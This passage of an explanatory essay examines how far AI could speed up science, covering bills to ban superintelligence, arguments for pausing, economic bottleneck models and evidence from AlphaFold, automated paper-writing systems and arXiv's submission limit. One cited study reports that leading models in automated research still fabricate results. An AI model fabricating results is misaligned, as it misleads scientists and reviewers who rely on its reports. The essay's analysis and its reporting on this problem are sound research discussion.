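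In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would go further. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set safety rules, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek agreements to ban superintelligence in other countries.

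The bill's effect would depend on its definition of superintelligence, which includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court could decide that leading models already fit that description. The ban would then cover AI used for office work and medicine, and the agency would have to supervise destroying those systems. A definition that required AI to be far better than people at nearly everything would avoid this problem, but the ban might then apply too late.

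### Whether automated research would make AI safer

Some people object that automated research is the best hope of making AI safe. Pachocki says the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need for defences against other dangerous AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this circular because it answers the danger of powerful AI with more powerful AI. The argument is only partly circular, since a company might need better defences against models that other people build. However, it is a much better argument for a cautious company to take part in an existing race than for there to be a race at all.

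Some evidence suggests that AI can do safety research. Anthropic gave a group of AI agents the open problem of how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% matched what the weak supervisor could do alone, and 100% matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week, and the agents reached 97% for about $18,000 in computing. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and safety research rarely has such a clear score. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

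Aguirre doubts that each generation of AI can safely align the next. He imagines a fern that charms a six-year-old into looking after it. The child writes instructions for a seven-year-old, who writes some for an eight-year-old, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Every step seems to work, but the company ends up doing what the fern wants only as far as its executives happen to care about ferns. The comparison is a little unfair, since developers train a model and don't just leave it instructions, but it shows why success at each step would not guarantee success over many steps.

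The institute's plan meets much of this objection by moving resources into safety research, which could use AI. But safety research is hard to separate from research that makes AI more capable. Pachocki says progress on alignment has usually been tied to general progress, as when companies trained models on people's ratings of their answers and made them both better behaved and more useful. Officials would have to either block some valuable safety work or let companies pursue more capable AI in the name of safety.

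### What delay would cost

Delay could also lead to more deaths if better AI would have found treatments sooner. Aguirre replies that almost everyone would still enjoy the benefits of waiting, whereas a disaster could be permanent. People who died in the meantime would not get those benefits.

As a rough calculation, suppose a one-year pause delays treatments that would save ten million lives a year, and the feared disaster would kill all eight billion people alive. The pause then saves more lives than are lost to the delay if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than one in 800 (10 million ÷ 8 billion). Even if AI could prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths a year, the threshold would be only about one in 130. Soares says experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at anywhere from 2% to over 90%, so even a small relative reduction could be enough. The disagreement therefore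 depends on how much a pause would lower the risk, and a year in which companies simply waited might not lower it.

A pause could even raise the risk. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an older discussion from AI Impacts, lists the common objection that faster work now may make later progress smoother. Companies would keep buying chips during a pause and could turn them all to AI R&D when it ended. The institute's plan has the same weakness, because a company could move its chips back from serving customers in an afternoon. Governments could reduce the danger by lifting the limit in stages.

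### Rivals who don't stop

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the economist Christian Catalini, who asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem among American companies. Each does better by racing, whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. New competitors also keep appearing. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reports that Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that aims to build self-improving AI, has raised $650 million.

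This is a strong objection to a country or company stopping alone, which is why Anthropic and the signatories asked for coordination. Ball thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start with. The institute adds that Chinese companies would face the same dangers once they automated their own research, so their government has its own reasons to cooperate. It is less certain whether either country could verify the other's compliance.

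America could also slow down briefly without an agreement and still stay ahead. The institute estimates that Chinese models are about eight months behind, and that stricter controls might at best extend the lead to more than two years. But if the slowdown lasted longer than the lead, whoever had kept going would have the most advanced models.

### An unproven danger

The Institute for Progress accepts that existing evidence can't establish how serious these dangers are, and that even full automation might not make AI improve any faster. Clymer and colleagues call their own accounts of rapid self-improvement speculative. Some critics suspect the signatories of advertising their products or seeking rules that would shut out competitors. Robert O'Callahan, who signed, replies in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that all the signatories he knows are sincere. They may well be, but they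 could still be wrong about how fast AI will improve.

A better reply is that the letter and the institute's plan ask mainly for preparation. If AI R&D never speeds up dangerously, no company will cross a well-chosen threshold, and the government will have spent a modest amount on expertise and security that it could use anyway. If it does, there may be no time to design a careful policy, and frightened politicians could adopt a crude one. The institute's example is a ban on data centres, which would hold back hospitals' use of AI along with research. By March 2026, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) had already drafted a moratorium on new data centres.

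Preparation is also risky because a government that can limit AI research for safety can also limit it to favour a company or hold on to power. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that tightly controlling AI would be "abandoning our values". The institute tries to guard against misuse by choosing measures that give officials more information but few new powers over companies. That makes its early steps easier to accept, but a government that later wanted to enforce a threshold would still need more power over companies.

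## How far science speeds up when part of it is automated

Heidari and Mohseni want people to choose the aims and make the final judgement, while Hosseini wants people in charge throughout. Such arrangements may slow science down, and a simple calculation gives a rough estimate of how much.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. Reading, coding, analysis and writing take 90 days, and choosing the question and judging the results take 10. If AI does the 90 days' work ten times faster, in 9 days, and people still take 10 days to do the rest, the project takes 19 days, which is about 5.3 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so it cannot become more than ten times faster.

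More generally, suppose a share s of the work becomes k times faster and the project still needs every task. The faster part takes s/k of the original time, and the rest takes 1 − s, as before. Dividing the old time by the new gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

As AI gets faster, s/k shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − s), which is ten when s is 0.9. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program will run if they speed up only part of it.

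Suppose a project takes people 100 days, 10 of which are spent on judgement. If AI does the other work twice as fast as people, the project takes 55 days, compared with 50 if AI also does the judgement. If AI works a hundred times as fast, the project takes about 11 days with human judgement and one day without. So a rule that reserves judgement for people could seem to add little delay when a university adopts it, but make projects take many times longer than necessary once AI is much faster. The 10% share is only an illustration, and the true share surely varies a lot between fields.

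### When one task can make up for another

The formula assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of each task. In practice, more of one task can often make up for less of another. A chemist with good predictions of which compounds will stick to a protein can do fewer laboratory tests. Before its October release, OpenAI didn't need an expert to judge which of 4,000 problems its model could solve, because running the model on all of them was cheap enough. Amodei's answer to slow clinical trials also relies on substitution. A trial needs only about a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large, so laboratory work that produces more effective drugs can make trials smaller.

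Economists often describe fairly easy substitution with the Cobb–Douglas formula:

output = A^s × H^(1−s)

Here A is the amount of work on the tasks AI speeds up, and H is the amount of work on the others. If A becomes k times larger and H stays the same, output becomes k^s times larger. With s = 0.9 and k = 10, output becomes about 7.9 times larger. Output has no ceiling, because another tenfold improvement in AI would multiply it by 7.9 again. Research would still stop without any human work, but a small amount of human work could support a very large output.

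| How much faster AI makes 90% of the work | Speed-up if tasks can't replace one another | Speed-up under Cobb–Douglas |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 times | 5.3 | 7.9 |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 63 |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 | 501 |

Two people who agree on how good AI will become can therefore disagree fiftyfold about how much it will speed up science. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the gap between the two groups to this point. Economists tend to think that "weak links", the tasks that delay all the others, seriously limit growth. Early data can't easily settle the disagreement, because the two formulas give nearly the same answer while AI's advantage is small, and nobody could tell a speed-up of 1.8 from one of 1.9 in the records of real laboratories.

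The elasticity of substitution is the usual measure of how well tasks replace one another. It is zero in the bottleneck formula and one in Cobb–Douglas. If it is above one, enough AI work could completely replace human work.

The elasticity probably differs between fields. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, points out that software developers can test almost everything on a computer, so AI can go from idea to test and back thousands of times. Drugs and computer chips need physical tests. Better predictions can reduce the number of these tests, but a doctor eventually has to give the drug to patients and wait for the results.

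### Sooner or more

A field can speed up by finishing each project sooner or by finishing more projects every year, and AI may help much more with one than the other. Suppose a new drug takes 12 years, with four for discovery and eight for trials and approval. If AI cuts discovery to almost nothing, the drug reaches patients in about eight years, which is 1.5 times as fast. More computing power can help AI find more drugs, but each would still need eight years of trials and approval.

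The number of new drugs each year also depends on clinical trials. Suppose hospitals can test 100 drugs a year and ten of them work. If AI proposes 1,000 equally promising drugs, hospitals can still test only 100, so patients still get ten. If AI picks better candidates, so that 20 of the 100 work, patients get twice as many new drugs. Getting ten times as many without better candidates would require ten times as many doctors and volunteers.

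A drug that arrives in eight years is too late for someone with five years to live, however many others arrive with it. Over several decades, the number of drugs may matter more than how soon they arrive. If a drug saves 50,000 lives a year, getting it four years sooner saves a total of 200,000 lives, while a second, equally effective drug saves another 200,000 every four years.

The wait matters much more when each discovery depends on the one before. If researchers need the results of one drug's trials to design the next, three generations of drugs take 36 years at the old speed and 24 at the new one. If Amodei is right that most major discoveries in biology don't depend on one another, such chains of discoveries are uncommon in that field. In mathematics, a chain can move quickly, as when OpenAI's agents went from the Euler equations to the Navier–Stokes equations within days.

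### Benjamin Jones's model

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives a more careful version of the calculation. Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, worked with Summers on the estimate of research's returns to society. His model addresses Amodei's 2024 question of how much extra intelligence helps when other things also limit progress.

In the model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget among many research tasks to make as much progress as possible. Its spending doesn't affect wages or the price of machines. People can do all the tasks equally well. Machines, which include microscopes as well as AI, can do some of them, and the laboratory uses a machine only where it gets more done per dollar than a person. AI's effect depends on how many of the tasks it can do, how good it is at them, and how hard it is to make up for doing less of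 one task by doing more of another.

Jones mostly assumes that substitution is difficult but not impossible, with an elasticity of one half. With s as the share of the budget that goes to the tasks AI improves, his result becomes

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/√k)²

For the 100-day project, this formula gives a speedup of 6.8, between the 5.3 and 7.9 that the simpler formulas give. The maximum speedup is 100 instead of ten, because a project can get by with somewhat less human work when AI work is plentiful.

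Jones then uses actual R&D spending in rich countries, about a third of which goes on things other than researchers' pay. If all of these became infinitely productive, research would go only 2.25 times faster. If only half of them did, because AI couldn't improve the buildings, materials and instruments such as telescopes that make up the rest, it would go 1.44 times faster. Even that would matter a great deal. Jones calculates that if productivity growth rose by about the same proportion, from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards in 150 years would be about 50 times today's, rather than about 15 times.

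The gains are much larger if AI also takes over tasks that researchers do now. The table shows the maximum research speedup if AI were infinitely good at everything it did. Jones gives the figures 4 and 225, and the others follow from his equations.

| Share of researchers' present tasks that AI takes over | Limit if all equipment also becomes infinitely productive | Limit if half of equipment spending is on things AI can't improve |
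|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 9 | 4 |
| 75% | 36 | 9 |
| 90% | 225 | 18 |
| 100% | none | 36 |

Jones concludes that the number of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. For research to go ten times faster, AI has to take over at least roughly half of researchers' tasks, and if it takes over only half, it has to be almost infinitely good at them. If it takes over 80%, machines only need to become about ten times as productive as they are now. Amodei also forecasts a roughly tenfold speedup in biology, and his virtual biologist would do most of a scientist's job, so he and Jones don't necessarily disagree. But if AI can't improve half of the equipment, it would have to take over nearly 80% of researchers' tasks for the same speedup, even if it were infinitely good at them.

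In the table, leaving the last tenth of researchers' tasks to people halves the maximum speed-up, from 36 to 18, when half of the equipment is unchanged. If all the equipment improved, only those tasks would keep the speed-up finite.

In the model, as AI's tasks become cheaper, the laboratory spends less on them, until nearly all its money goes to people and to whatever else is still slow. Jones discussed this in *AI in Research & Development* (Jones, 2026), a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. His host, the economist Huiyu Li, said that since she began using coding agents she is often the bottleneck in her own research, and suggested that this might mean job security. Jones agreed, but added that bottlenecks can also slow growth. People who keep frontier science for themselves could therefore be very well paid while slowing its progress.

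The model measures progress per dollar and doesn't include waiting times. A speed-up of 2.25 could therefore mean about twice as many drugs, each taking as long to develop as before. Most people would expect more than that if told science was going twice as fast.

### How strong the bottlenecks are

Jones's elasticity of one half comes mainly from a 2019 study he did with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They examined teams in hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found that in the typical field, a team's success is close to the harmonic mean of its members' abilities, a kind of average that stays near the lowest values. Jones says "Bottlenecks kill infinities" because the harmonic mean of one and infinity is only two.

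The study is indirect evidence about AI because it compares people rather than tasks. A weak colleague can spoil a paper, for example by making a mistake nobody catches, while a slow task may only delay it.

Jones also points to tools that scientists already have. A computer can run a regression on a million observations in seconds, which would take him a lifetime by hand. Yet he doesn't think economists now understand the economy ten times faster. AlphaFold solved an important problem in biology, but designing a drug requires many further steps. Over about five decades, the number of calculations a dollar buys rose by a factor of around 10^17, while total factor productivity only tripled.

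These examples are good evidence that doing a few tasks extremely well isn't enough to speed up science greatly. They are much weaker evidence about AI that can do most tasks, which no earlier tool could. Jones's own model predicts enormous gains from such AI, and in 2025 he named pure mathematics and software design as fields where they might occur. The many proofs that appeared in 2026 are consistent with that prediction.

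He also points out that a student who answers 98% of questions correctly gets an excellent mark, but a rocket with 2% of its parts faulty may not fly. AI can therefore do well on tests and still be too unreliable to work unsupervised on a project where every step has to be right. Lean, a program that checks proofs, removes much of this difficulty in mathematics.

### What stays hard to improve

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones make the longer-run argument that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In a talk, Benjamin Jones gave the example of restaurants. Waiters and cooks work much as they did 50 years ago, while computers have improved enormously, and people now spend far more on eating out than on computers.

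Aghion and colleagues apply the same reasoning to research. Suppose AI takes over a batch of research tasks and then no more. If tasks can't easily replace one another, scientists produce more new ideas than before, but the long-run growth rate usually returns to what it was because it still depends on the number of researchers. With a Cobb–Douglas production function, growth would be permanently faster.

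Growth can also stay faster if automation never stops. Suppose AI takes over 5% of the remaining human tasks each year. After about 14 years, people do half as many tasks, so with the same number of scientists, each task can have twice as many people. After another 14 years, the number per task has doubled again. A rule that permanently reserved some tasks for people would end this process once AI had taken over all the others. The growth rate would then fall back, on top of the one-off loss of speed.

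In the model, growth would accelerate without limit if AI took over every task in producing new ideas. Whether anything like this could happen depends on the feedback loop in AI research.

Some historical evidence from Jones and Tonetti supports Benjamin Jones's view that spreading machines to new tasks matters more than improving them at old ones. They estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but existing kinds of machine had kept improving as they did, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened. With a lower elasticity, the figure is 57%. Both figures rely on estimates of automation obtained by querying ChatGPT, and the results become much weaker if the true rate of automation was only half as high. They also concern business in general,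 not research.

### Why the human share won't stay fixed

All these calculations assume a fixed list of tasks divided between AI and people. The human share may shrink, and the results are very sensitive to its size. In the bottleneck formula, if AI is a hundred times faster at 90% of the work, research speeds up 9.2 times. Making AI a thousand times faster raises that only to 9.9. If AI stays a hundred times faster but its share rises to 95%, research speeds up 16.8 times, and at 99% it speeds up about 50 times.

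Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects large gains to come late because AI would first have to take over the vast majority of the weak links. He notes that people still have to decide which hypothesis to test. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about Jones's work, puts his fastest scenario at 13% economic growth by 2040 but predicts at least 30% because it expects earlier automation. Better AI can take over only the tasks that people do because AI can't, so any tasks that society has decided to keep for people would remain.

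People can also move to the tasks that remain. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI did a third of the economy's work infinitely well and everyone else carried on as before, output would rise by less than a fifth. By the same reasoning, output would rise by nearly 80% if the freed workers and equipment all moved to the remaining work and were just as productive there. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, also find that slow industries hold back the American economy very little if workers and capital can move freely.

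In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb describe how a single worker uses the time saved by a machine to do the remaining tasks better. A professor who no longer writes code could spend two days a week, instead of two hours, thinking about which experiment to do next. It's much less clear that laboratories could turn everyone who used to analyse data into a good judge of research questions.

New tasks also appear, and they often slow the work down. If people need another 10 days to check AI's work in the 100-day project, it takes 29 days. That makes it 3.4 times faster instead of 5.3, and the maximum speedup falls from ten times to five. Jones and Tonetti explain that when every task is essential, adding one can easily reduce output, because it is one more weak link. Particle physics may be an example. Benjamin Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's comments that computers transformed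 some of the field's key tasks, but people still do a large share of the important ones.

Some new tasks don't have to delay the result. Scientists can explain how a drug works after doctors have started prescribing it, as Heidari and Mohseni accept, but its safety has to be checked first.

### The price in mathematics and in medicine

The slowdown from keeping people in research also depends on what else is slow. Mathematicians don't have to wait for experiments, so if AI could do all of their work a hundred times faster, leaving a tenth of it to people would cut the speed-up from 100 times to about nine.

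Suppose a medical project spends half its time waiting for cells, animals and patients, 40% on work that AI can do, and 10% on human judgement. If AI did its 40% instantly, the project would be 1.7 times faster. If AI also made the judgements instantly, the project would be twice as fast. Leaving the judgement to people would therefore make the project about a sixth slower than giving it to AI, or about 30% slower by Jones's formula.

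So the human part slows progress far less in medicine, where delay leads to deaths, than in mathematics, where it usually doesn't. This supports Heidari and Mohseni's argument, which seemed weakest in medicine. Losing a sixth of medical progress could still mean a great many deaths, but laboratories might avoid some of that loss by changing when people do their part. Scientists can judge the previous experiment and plan the next one while the current one is running, and any work they finish before it ends causes no delay.

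## What AI has done to scientific output so far

Measuring how much AI has sped up science requires records of real research, because formulas can only show how much it might. Most of these records count papers. Scientists who use AI publish more papers than those who don't, but it is much less clear that they discover more.

The largest study, by Hao, Xu and colleagues, covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025 (*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026). They trained a language model to recognise, from titles and abstracts, which papers had used AI, and it identified about 311,000, or 0.75%. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it also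 led their first project 1.4 years sooner.

AI may not be the cause of a good part of the gap in output. Someone who writes more papers has more chances to write one that uses AI. If every paper had the same 0.75% chance of using it, a scientist with four papers would have a 3% chance of counting as an AI user, and a scientist with 40 papers a 26% chance. AI users would then look much more productive even if AI had not helped them. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, which makes this less worrying, but they accept that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

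The study also provides little evidence about chatbots, because the AI methods that appeared most often in the papers include statistical techniques that scientists were using long before ChatGPT.

### Whether research is getting narrower

Hao and colleagues found that research using AI covers a smaller range of topics. They represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then compared the spread of equal-sized batches of papers that did and didn't use AI. The AI batches were typically 4.63% narrower. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that many researchers were working on the same popular problems without building on each other's results. These researchers seemed to favor topics with plentiful data.

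AI papers cover a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers. The abstract describes this as AI adoption shrinking the range of topics scientists study, but the comparison doesn't measure that change. AI papers may be closer together partly because they share a method, as papers that all used electron microscopes probably would be. If AI papers add to other research rather than replace it, they can't make science as a whole narrower.

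*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 to measure how much the technical vocabulary of randomly chosen pairs of papers overlapped. In mathematics and physics, the overlap hardly changed. Computer science papers had been growing more alike since well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, as more of the field moved into deep learning. Papers in the health and life sciences seemed to converge quickly after 2022, but most of that convergence disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases, such as those about licences and authors' contributions.

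Both studies could be right, since AI papers may be narrower than others but too rare to affect the average. The vocabulary measure is also crude, because two random papers share so few terms that the score is always close to its maximum. It doesn't assess the quality of the ideas either.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that papers using AI combine existing ideas in newer ways and receive more citations, though this depends on how scientists use AI. Research could still be crowding somewhat into the same topics, because a hundred papers on one well-studied disease can each contain something new.

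### More papers and better prose

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied chatbots more directly, using 2.1 million papers posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on three preprint servers, websites where researchers share work before peer review. They had an OpenAI model rewrite old abstracts to find which words it used more often than the original writers, then looked for the same pattern in new abstracts. They tracked authors before and after their first abstract with signs of AI help and compared them with similar authors whose abstracts showed none.

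After adopting AI, scientists posted 36% more papers on arXiv, which mainly covers mathematics, physics and computing. The increase was 53% on bioRxiv, a biology server, and 60% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences. The increase ranged from 43% to 89% for scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions, and from 24% to 46% for those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. AI therefore probably helped a great deal by making it easier to write in English.

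These figures may be too high for a similar reason to Hao and colleagues'. A scientist with several projects about to finish is likely to write more papers and to try a chatbot in the same year. The detection method also misses people who edit the AI's text heavily.

Even if the increase is real, more papers don't necessarily mean more knowledge. A team can split one result across three papers, which triples its output without telling readers anything more. Every paper also takes reviewers' and readers' time, so if AI speeds up writing but not checking, checking becomes the bottleneck.

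Checking papers may already be getting harder. Kusumegi and colleagues found that papers with more complex prose were more likely to reach a journal or conference if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were written with it. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference. Polished writing used to be weak evidence of careful work because it took effort. Now an editor has to read further to find out that a paper is poor, or rely on the author's reputation, which would hurt many of the scientists whom AI has helped to write in English.

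More encouragingly, authors who adopted AI cited more books and slightly newer, less famous papers, so AI doesn't seem to have confined their reading to older, well-known work.

### What AlphaFold changed

AlphaFold is a clearer test of AI's effect on scientific output than chatbots are, because it does one well-defined task and became available suddenly. In July 2021 Google DeepMind released hundreds of thousands of protein structures predicted by AlphaFold 2, and many more followed. Finding one structure by experiment could take years and cost about $100,000.

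Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026) describes a laboratory that had identified a key protein in zebrafish reproduction but lacked the expertise to work out its structure. Without AlphaFold, the researchers would have had to wait for someone else to do it. AlphaFold's predicted structure let them design experiments on what the protein does, and they eventually published the work in *Cell*, a leading biology journal.

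After AlphaFold's release, biologists kept determining protein structures by experiment, although Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, had expected that they might stop. Researchers deposited new structures at about the same rate up to early 2024, when the data end, and top journals kept publishing them. This may be partly because experts like doing what they trained to do. Experiments also remain useful because AlphaFold sometimes puts parts of a protein in the wrong place, even when its confidence score is high. It also usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a drug designer may need the shape the protein takes when a drug is attached to it.

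Experimenters used AlphaFold's predictions to help determine protein structures. In the most common technique, they fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work backwards from the resulting pattern to the structure. This is easier if they can start from the structure of a similar protein, but for some proteins no similar structure was known, so researchers had to work without one. By the end of the period, among the structures of such proteins that were solved with a starting model, more than half used one from AlphaFold.

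AlphaFold also changed which proteins biologists study. Hill and Stein studied about 550,000 well-documented proteins. Only about 8% had an experimental structure before AlphaFold, and its predictions added little for those but a lot for the rest. After the release, the number of papers on proteins without an experimental structure grew by 16% to 25% relative to those with one, and by 2024 the gap had reached 35% to 40%. Some of this may be scientists moving away from familiar proteins, so total research may not have grown by as much.

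*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) found a similar change in experimentally determined protein structures. The share that were new, meaning that nobody had determined the structure of a closely similar protein, had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. After AlphaFold it stopped falling, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the old trend. The change was concentrated in papers that cited AlphaFold and in proteins for which it made high-confidence predictions.

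AlphaFold widened research, while other AI seems to narrow it. Sun and colleagues think the difference depends on where a tool most improves the odds of success. Suppose a biologist has a 60% chance of success with a familiar protein and a 10% chance with an unfamiliar one, but success with the unfamiliar one would be a much bigger discovery. A tool that raises these chances to 65% and 30% makes the unfamiliar protein more attractive. If it raises them to 90% and 11%, the biologist has more reason to stay with the familiar one. AlphaFold seems to help most with unfamiliar proteins, because it has learned patterns that also hold for proteins unlike those in its training data.

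Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, studied five million publications, clinical articles, patents and protein structures. They found that researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted 45% to 49% more experimental structures than others in the field. Since Hill and Stein found that the total number submitted barely changed, AlphaFold may have attracted people who were already about to submit more, or other researchers may have submitted fewer. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson tried to match similar researchers but couldn't rule out that AlphaFold users already differed from the rest. They also measured AlphaFold use by citations, which probably overstates how much people relied on the tool.

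AlphaFold's users published only 2.5% more papers, a much smaller increase than that found among people who used chatbots to help them write, although the studies used different methods. Yet AlphaFold earned its makers a Nobel Prize, and hardly anyone would conclude that the chatbots did more for biology. This is probably the best reason not to measure scientific progress by counting papers.

### Why new drugs haven't followed

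Drug development hasn't yet sped up in the same way. Hill and Stein looked at laboratory tests of whether small molecules attach to a protein, one of the first steps towards a drug. They found no increase in tests on proteins whose structures AlphaFold had newly predicted in the three years after its release. The estimate is imprecise because such tests cover very few proteins, and it leaves out tests that drug companies never publish.

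Hill and Stein doubt one possible explanation, that biologists had already solved the structures of most proteins that matter for medicine. An American government programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, but approved drugs target only about 15% of them.

They think it more likely that a protein's structure alone isn't enough for a company to start testing drugs. Before paying for tests, a company wants to know what the protein does and whether changing it would help patients. Finding out takes experiments in cells and animals. Papers on how the newly predicted proteins relate to disease have increased markedly, so tests of possible drugs may follow in a few years. Even then, clinical trials would take a long time. Hill told Kellogg Insight that "there is no single task that you could fully automate" that would have a meaningful effect on the rate of drug discovery.

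Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* suggests that five years may be too short to see results. That is surely true of approved drugs, but the lack of early tests is more informative because those could have started within months.

### Papers by the hundred

AlphaFold does one task, but some systems now produce whole papers. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese company Analemma whose agents propose a machine-learning project, plan it, run the experiments and write it up. The system began a public run in February 2026 and wrote 100 short papers in 228 hours, according to 知识分子's *AI让科研变成“科学自动机”，副作用是什么？* (2026), an essay by a professor at the University of Hong Kong. *From FARS to Vibe Research* (Ghebremeskel, Goredema and colleagues) gives the final total as 166 papers in about 417 hours, at a cost of $186,000, or about $1,100 a paper.

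AI reviewing software from Stanford gave the first 100 FARS papers an average score of 5.05 out of 10. The average was 4.21 for human submissions to ICLR 2026 and 5.39 for the accepted ones. FARS therefore looks better than the typical human author, but only if the software judges papers as well as the conference's reviewers do. The software doesn't check a paper's code or data, so it would miss invented results in a well-written manuscript. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) warns that even leading models still fabricate results and overlook hidden errors.

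People who looked more closely were less impressed. Tang and colleagues report that structured reviews of 140 of the papers found recurring failures. According to the 知识分子 essay, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University said the FARS papers would rank in the bottom half compared with the work of average doctoral students there. That is one person's impression, but average doctoral students at a leading university are not a low standard for software that writes a paper every two and a half hours.

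Such papers may soon cost almost nothing to produce. *How Far Are We From True Auto Research?* reports that Claude Code, a general coding agent from Anthropic, wrote 39 papers for a listed cost of $200. The same Stanford software gave them an average score of 5.45, higher than FARS's average. Whether other researchers build on the results would be a better test than any review score, but they have had little time to do so.

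### arXiv's limit on submissions

arXiv already has trouble keeping up. It received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Submissions had taken less than ten years to double and then doubled again in two. The latest month's also led to almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and volunteer moderators. Some of the growth consisted of "salami papers", which are thin slices of what could have been one study, as 闻乐 (2026) reports.

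From October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, including rejected papers. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Under an earlier rule, authors already risked a year's suspension if they left unchecked AI output in their papers, such as references to papers that don't exist (CERN Courier, 2026).

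The limit may do little to reduce the total number of submissions. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns, as the blogger telescoper (2026) points out. Most scientists never wrote more than two papers a month anyway, and a limit on each person can't stop more people from submitting.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on moderators' time rather than on how much science people do. She has a point, because under arXiv's submission limit one person would need 30 years to submit OpenAI's 722 October manuscripts, even if every proof were correct. But without a limit, a few people with good agents could take up most of the volunteer moderators' time. A fairer rule might let authors submit more if a computer can check their results, though this would mostly help mathematicians.

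### The study that MIT disowned

In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper that for a few months seemed to provide much better evidence. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* described a large American company that had given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing materials, choosing at random which teams got it first. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Newspapers and other researchers cited the paper widely, and two prominent MIT economists praised it.

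In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked arXiv to withdraw the paper. MIT gave no details, citing student privacy, but said Toner-Rodgers was no longer at the university.

The paper would have shown whether the AI tool caused the gain and whether discoveries led to new products, which publication records can't show. Chance decided who got the tool, so the gain could not have been explained by eager or talented scientists choosing it for themselves. The paper also claimed that AI took over more than half of the work of generating ideas, and that the best scientists gained most because they could tell which of its suggestions were worth testing. This would have been direct evidence that human judgement becomes more valuable when AI generates the ideas. People may still believe this for other reasons, but the study is no longer valid evidence for it.

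### What the records say about each division of labour

The remaining evidence best supports leaving frontier science to people and giving AI particular tasks. Biologists who used AlphaFold still chose which proteins to study and did the experiments, and their field moved into less familiar areas. The field didn't produce many more papers or, so far, more tests of possible drugs. Moving into less familiar areas is a benefit, but a much smaller one than Amodei expects from AI that does most of a biologist's job.

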